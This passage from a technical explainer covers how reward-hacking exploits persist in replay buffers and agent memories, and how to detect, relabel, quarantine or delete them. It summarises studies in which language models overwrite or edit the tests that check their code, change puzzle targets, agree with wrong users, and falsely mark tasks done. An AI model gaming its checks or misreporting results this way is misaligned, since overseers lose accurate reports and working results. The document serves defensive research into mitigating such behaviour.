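PEBBLE can relabel any transition because its reward model uses only information stored in the buffer. The corrected doorway reward depends on whether the robot was carrying a parcel and whether it had already earned points for that parcel. If the state doesn't include these facts, the engineer may be able to infer them from the preceding steps, but a reservoir of scattered single transitions no longer has those steps. The engineer then has to delete the doorway transitions or find the missing facts elsewhere, such as in the mail room's delivery log.

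In language-model training, correcting one answer's reward also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group. Suppose two of eight answers received a reward of 1, and one of them was an exploit. Under GRPO, each has an advantage of 1.73. When the exploit's reward is corrected to 0, its advantage falls to −0.38 and the legitimate answer's advantage rises to 2.65. An engineer who stores answers individually, as Yoo and colleagues did, therefore also needs to keep the rewards of the other answers in the group.

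Correcting the rewards does not immediately correct the values. If the robot earned 5 points on every fourth step of its doorway routine, then with γ = 0.99 the routine was worth about 127. After relabelling, the reward for each of those steps is 0, but the target still includes 0.99 times the network's estimate for the next state. Each full round of updates therefore removes only about 1% of the inflated value, which takes roughly 230 rounds to fall to a tenth. The robot will drop the routine sooner if real deliveries have a high value. Reinitialising the value network, as described in the part on resets, also removes the inflated estimates.

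### How long an exploit lasts in an oldest-first buffer

Suppose nobody relabels any transitions. The robot's buffer is full at a million transitions and drops the oldest first. Two per cent of them, or 20,000, are doorway exploits, spread evenly through the buffer. With a replay ratio of 0.25 and batches of 32, the algorithm samples an average of eight stored transitions for every new step.

From the moment the designer fixes the reward, new transitions carry correct rewards. The share of old transitions falls steadily from 100% to zero over the next million steps, and averages a half. The number of exploits that the algorithm still draws with their old rewards is

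8 × 1,000,000 × ½ × 0.02 = 80,000

which is about four draws for each stored exploit. Three-quarters of these draws happen in the first half-million steps. At 50 steps a second, the buffer needs about five and a half hours to turn over.

The 80,000 draws make up only 1% of the training in that period, but they may supply most of the network's training on the doorway. If the robot keeps using the trick as often as before, half of the doorway recordings will have a reward of 5 and half a reward of 0 by the midpoint, so the network will predict about 2.5. If the robot stops using the trick, no corrected examples arrive, and the remaining recordings, which still have a reward of 5, can lead it back to the doorway. Relabelling 20,000 transitions would prevent both problems.

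### Why keeping the highest rewards can keep exploits forever

A buffer that evicts the transition with the lowest reward, one of the rules compared earlier, does not replace all its contents over time in this way. Suppose it holds 10,000 transitions, and an exploit always earns more reward than the best intended behaviour. If 2% of new transitions are exploits, they will fill the buffer after 500,000 transitions. Correcting the reward function then does not remove them, because no new transition can earn enough reward to replace one, so they stay until someone relabels or deletes them.

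High scores can come mostly from exploits. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with PPO to earn high scores from a reward model. The scores kept rising while the quality of the answers, as judged by another language model, fell. After one pass through the data, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time on one benchmark, with a correction for length. They conclude that hacking is most likely where rewards are high, and they recommend a reward that levels off.

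In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted exploits among responses that a reward model scored above 0.85. On programming tasks, 303 of 305 were exploits, such as answers written only to pass the visible tests. In a test of whether models agree with users who are wrong, 74 of 106 were exploits. A buffer that admitted only these high-scoring responses would have held mostly exploits.

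Neither group trained on such a buffer, so the claim that it would preserve reward hacking is an inference from how the rule works and how exploits tend to score.

### Experiments on stored exploits

No one seems to have directly tested how long an exploit survives when a faulty reward is fixed halfway through training but the old replay buffer is kept. The closest experiment concerns a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models two editable files. One held an arithmetic puzzle, which required combining given numbers to reach a target, and the other held the code that checked the solution. The training reward was 1 if the check passed. The researchers also computed a true reward, which was 1 only if the model had solved the original puzzle, but did not use it in training.

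The researchers had a stronger model, o4-mini, write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Filtering by reward is common practice, but about 1.2% of the kept solutions, roughly 190, were exploits. Finding these required the original puzzle as well as the edited files, because a model that had changed the target could appear to have solved the puzzle.

With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered solutions before reinforcement learning. These models hardly ever cheated after fine-tuning, but several started within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached cheating rates of 80–90%. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

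Fine-tuning itself might explain some of this difference. A second test therefore kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Cheating began earlier when the data contained more exploits. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, ended up cheating about 19% of the time with 5% exploits, and roughly half the time with 10% or 20%.

The type of cheating also suggests that the fine-tuned model learned it from the stored examples. Many of o4-mini's exploits altered the checking code, and nearly all the exploits of a model fine-tuned on them did the same. A model that had learned to cheat without the examples always changed the puzzle's target instead. This comparison covers only two models, which differ in size.

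The faulty reward stayed in place throughout reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that a few stored exploits can start a habit that a faulty reward then strengthens, but it does not show that the habit would persist under a corrected reward.

*ExGRPO* (2025) describes a related problem in an actual replay buffer. Some answers reach the right result through flawed reasoning, and replaying them repeatedly can entrench the flaws, which the paper calls a "snowball effect". These answers earn the same reward as sound ones, though they are not deliberate exploits. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the answers that earned full reward. Zhang and colleagues probably replayed many such answers among the correct ones, although replay still improved accuracy in their work.

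FAPO also found that flawed answers help a model make quick progress early in training. Penalising them slowed the early gains but led to better results later. A strict admission rule may therefore help more once the model can produce sound answers.

### Deleting an exploit or penalising it

Deleting an exploit from the training data stops the algorithm from rewarding it but does not teach the policy to avoid it. If someone deletes the doorway transitions, the value network may keep its old high estimate for stepping through the doorway, because the buffer has no data left to correct it. Keeping the transitions and changing their rewards to 0 would lower that estimate.

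*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found a similar weakness when training language models that could overwrite the tests for their own code. The researchers counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the test without also solving the problem. Removing only these hacks left in answers that overwrote the test and solved the problem. Those answers still earned the full reward, so training continued to promote overwriting. The paper therefore also combines removal with a monitor that flags answers more readily, to catch these overwriting attempts too.

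Deleting bad experience and penalising it both depend on detecting it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a monitor could recognise only some kinds of hack. Whether the researchers removed the detected hacks or penalised them, the models kept hacking, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. The paper instead trains the model so that hacking behaviour collects in a small, separate set of weights, then switches those weights off. This reduced hacking from up to 38% of attempts to almost none. The resulting models also solved about 16 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks than the original model did. The method can't fix a model already trained in the usual way, because the separation has to happen during training.

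### Keeping exploits to train a detector

Exploits that would harm a policy can be useful for training a detector. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues train two networks against a fixed reward model. The Hacker, a language model, searches for answers that score highly without being good. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine.

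The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is one. Each prompt comes with an answer that people preferred and one that they rejected, and the researchers give each Hacker answer the score

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the answer's reward exceeds that of the preferred answer, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer earns 2, the rejected answer earns 1 and the Hacker's answer earns 4, G is 2. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. With G at 2, an answer with C = 0.9 scores 0.2 and is probably just very good. If C is 0.2, the score is 1.6, which suggests an exploit.

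A buffer with 1,000 places stores past exploits, so that the Auditor does not forget old tricks while it learns to recognise new ones. An answer enters only if S is high and the Auditor still believes it to be genuine. When the buffer is full, the algorithm removes the exploits that the Auditor now detects easily. The buffer size had a clear effect on the final model, here Llama-3.1-8B:

| Places in the buffer | Agrees with wrong users | Games the code tests | Auditor's AUC |
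|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40.7% | 25.0% | 0.77 |
| 500 | 38.4% | 21.5% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 36.4% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 36.3% | 18.1% | 0.82 |

The AUC is the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit. With ordinary PPO, the model agreed with wrong users 67.6% of the time and gamed the tests 56.9% of the time.

Once the Auditor is ready, the researchers train a new policy with the reward

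reward × A^γ

where A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine. In this formula γ is not a discount factor but sets the strength of the correction, usually at 2. Genuine answers with high rewards had an average A of 0.89, and exploits 0.21. At those values, a genuine answer keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit 4%. The new policy never trains on the stored exploits, so they can't teach it anything directly.

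The method requires access to the reward model's internals, and it cannot detect faults that come from the human preferences themselves. The eviction rule also removes easy exploits, so if the Auditor later forgets one, the buffer no longer has a copy to retrain it on. Keeping an archive of removed exploits would be sensible.

Some methods show the policy its own mistakes, with a training signal that marks them as mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores the beginnings of unsafe chains of reasoning and rewards the model for recovering from them. It doesn't add the resulting attempts to the buffer, so errors cannot build on earlier errors. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025) stores a model's worst recent reasoning for each problem and shows it to the model as something to improve on.

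### Written task memories

Many language-model agents store written records of past tasks, retrieve the most similar ones when a new task arrives, and put them in the prompt as examples. An agent can therefore repeat a recorded mistake even without any training.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what to put in such a memory. They used three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model:

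- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It worked through 2,392 questions and retrieved four records for each.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 test cases and retrieved one record for each.
- The CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. It had 1,200 test cases and retrieved three records for each.

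Each agent began with 100 or 180 records. The researchers compared four admission rules. A fixed memory accepts nothing new, and an add-all memory accepts everything. Under coarse admission, a language model judges whether the task went well. Under strict admission, a program compares the result with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

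| Admission rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Add all | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Coarse | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Strict | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. For the third, the differences between the first three rules are smaller than the statistical noise. Strict admission worked best for all three agents, but it used the correct answer to every task, which a working agent rarely has. Coarse admission, which is a more realistic test, helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver did worse with it than with a fixed memory.

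EHRAgent's coarse judge was very lenient. The agent answered about 750 questions correctly but added 1,781 records to its memory, so at least 58% of the new records contained wrong answers. Its accuracy was still nearly double what it was with the fixed memory. A memory with many wrong answers can apparently still be useful, although one with fewer worked better.

### How a wrong record spreads

The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience following. It helps when the record is right, but the agent also tends to copy errors from wrong records, and add-all admission then stores each copy as a new record.

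Errors can accumulate in memory, as in a simple model where an agent fails 20% of tasks when it retrieves a correct record and 80% when it retrieves a wrong one. The agent starts with only correct records in memory and then always retrieves a record from the previous batch of tasks. With add-all admission, its failure rate is 20% in the first batch, 32% in the second and 39% in the third, and levels off at 50%. If the agent stores only correct records, the rate stays at 20%.

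To measure the effect in AgentDriver, the researchers had the agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. From the start, the agent did better with the corrected records. The gap widened with more tasks under add-all and coarse admission. Under strict admission it closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own records worked slightly better than the corrected ones. In another test, random errors in the initial memory made performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new.

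### Deleting records that are unused or unhelpful

Xiong and colleagues also compared rules for removing records. One rule deletes records that the agent has rarely used. For EHRAgent, this meant any record it had not retrieved during the last 200 tasks. Another deletes records that the agent retrieved for tasks it then did poorly on. Once EHRAgent had retrieved a record about five times, the record was removed if average success on those tasks was 0.7 or less under strict judging. A third rule combined the two tests. The paper's formula removes a record only if it fails both, but the combined rule usually left fewer records than either rule alone, so failing one was probably enough.

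| Agent and judge | No deletion | Unused | Unhelpful | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, strict | 38.9 (1,012) | 39.0 (302) | 42.7 (784) | 42.9 (248) |
| AgentDriver, strict | 50.9 (1,178) | 50.9 (467) | 51.8 (846) | 49.8 (323) |
| CIC-IoT, strict | 63.3 (860) | 61.8 (148) | 67.7 (755) | 63.5 (82) |
| EHRAgent, coarse | 31.4 (1,881) | 30.3 (379) | 32.0 (1,818) | 29.5 (377) |
| AgentDriver, coarse | 37.0 (1,161) | 36.4 (426) | 34.0 (1,019) | 35.6 (372) |
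| CIC-IoT, coarse | 60.7 (1,083) | 59.6 (163) | 53.1 (1,115) | 53.8 (160) |

Deleting unused records cut the memory by 60% or more and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. With a strict judge, deleting unhelpful records raised EHRAgent's accuracy by about four points and the CIC-IoT agent's by more than four. Many of the deleted records matched the new task well but did not lead the agent to a similar output, so it gained little from them. With a coarse judge, the same rule lowered the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy by almost eight points, presumably because it removed good records. An engineer without a reliable judge is better off deleting only records the agent doesn't use.

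The researchers then sorted the tasks for EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three groups of similar tasks and presented the groups one after another. Performance generally stayed close to that in the original order. For EHRAgent, deleting only unhelpful records did worse than the combined rule, probably because a record from an earlier group keeps its good average even when it no longer suits the current tasks. The test for unused records removes such a record.

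They also limited EHRAgent's memory to 100 records. After each task, the agent dropped unused records and then, if still over the limit, the one with the lowest average success. This pruned memory clearly beat the fixed memory of the same size. On AgentDriver with a strict judge, the benefit of a larger memory gradually levelled off.

### Later tests of selective memory

Later work supports storing experience selectively. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) found that storing lessons only from successful tasks usually beat storing lessons from all of them. Its agents also delete lessons that they retrieve often without benefit. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a language model kept rewriting its memory as new experience came in, and small errors accumulated. In one case, the agent got worse at the problems it had drawn the lessons from. Preventing the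 model from rewriting old entries helped, but keeping the raw records worked better than any of the rewriting schemes.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared memories directly on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all in text. They used three language models, which gives nine combinations. Averaging the published success rates over these gives:

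| What the agent stores | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Rules, summaries and past attempts | 49.3% |
| Past attempts | 53.5% |
| Past attempts, with guidance written for one task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Adding rules to the past attempts lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. The agent in the last row also learns from results whether to write guidance and what kind, so discarding the guidance accounts for only part of its lead.

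Wang and colleagues explain that deleting a bad rule may not be enough, because an agent could relearn it from records made while following it. Suppose the delivery robot notes on a rainy day that it should avoid the loading ramp. For a month it takes a longer route and records many successful deliveries. An engineer then deletes the note. When the robot next summarises its records, it may conclude again that the long route is best. The researchers found links between old rules and newly written ones that fit this explanation but do not prove it.

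Another way to reduce the damage from a flawed record is to restrict when the agent sees it. In *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent starts with a short document from a related task and gets the detailed record of the earlier solution only if it begins to struggle. An agent that is doing well therefore never sees the detailed record and cannot copy its mistakes.

### Memories that reward shortcuts

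A written memory can also produce reward hacking. If the delivery robot gets better ratings for fast deliveries, its highest-rated records may be those in which it marked a parcel as delivered before handing it over. If it stores and retrieves its highest-rated records, it will learn to do this more often. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the same process in settings including sales, medicine and finance.

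*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested this kind of drift. None of the language models did anything unsafe without a memory, but some did when given accumulated records of past successes and failures. In one test, the agent's behaviour was stable for many rounds and then suddenly became much worse at round 60, so a short trial would have missed the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also tests agents that store their highest-rated interactions.

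Rejecting failed tasks doesn't solve this, because the records come from tasks that earned good ratings. The judge has to check both the rating and how the agent achieved the result.

### Quarantine, repair and a test of the weights

The following procedure combines these results. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Quarantine the suspect items first. Stop the algorithm from drawing them and the agent from retrieving them, but keep a copy. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) points out that deleting a record can do damage that appears only much later, when nobody can undo it.
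2. Correct the reward, and try it on known exploits and known good behaviour before changing the buffer.
3. Look for exploits that the detector missed. If an engineer checks 200 random items that it did not flag and finds no exploits, the true share is probably below 1.5%. The items with the highest rewards deserve a separate check.
4. Relabel every item whose record is complete enough, including the honest ones, so that the whole buffer uses the same reward. Recompute any stored advantages, multi-step totals and priorities that used the old reward.
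5. Delete from the policy's training data whatever is impossible to relabel. Keep the exploits separately to train a detector.
6. In a written memory, also quarantine the records that the agent produced after reading a bad one, and rewrite any summaries from the remaining records. This requires a log of which records the agent retrieved for each task.
7. Test whether the behaviour persists in the weights. Run the agent with an empty memory, in situations where the exploit is still possible, and count how often it tries.
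8. If the count is zero, take a copy of the policy and continue training it in a simulator with the loophole open. Do the same with a policy that never trained on the exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, fine-tuned models looked clean until reinforcement learning brought the cheating out, so a test without further training can give false reassurance.

| Result of the tests | Where the problem probably lies | What to do |
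|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stops when the memory is empty | Written records | Trace the bad records and everything the agent wrote after reading them |
| It continues with an empty memory | The weights | Train on the relabelled exploits, then test again |
| It is absent at first but returns sooner than in the comparison policy | A habit left in the weights | Go back to a checkpoint from before the exploit, or reset the network and retrain it on the corrected buffer |
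| Detected exploits become rarer, but real performance doesn't improve | Exploits that the detector misses | Inspect high-reward attempts by hand and extend the detector |

For the delivery robot, the real measure in the last row is the number of parcels that reach their recipients. The engineer should take that number from the recipients' signatures, because the robot can influence the doorway sensor and its own delivery log.
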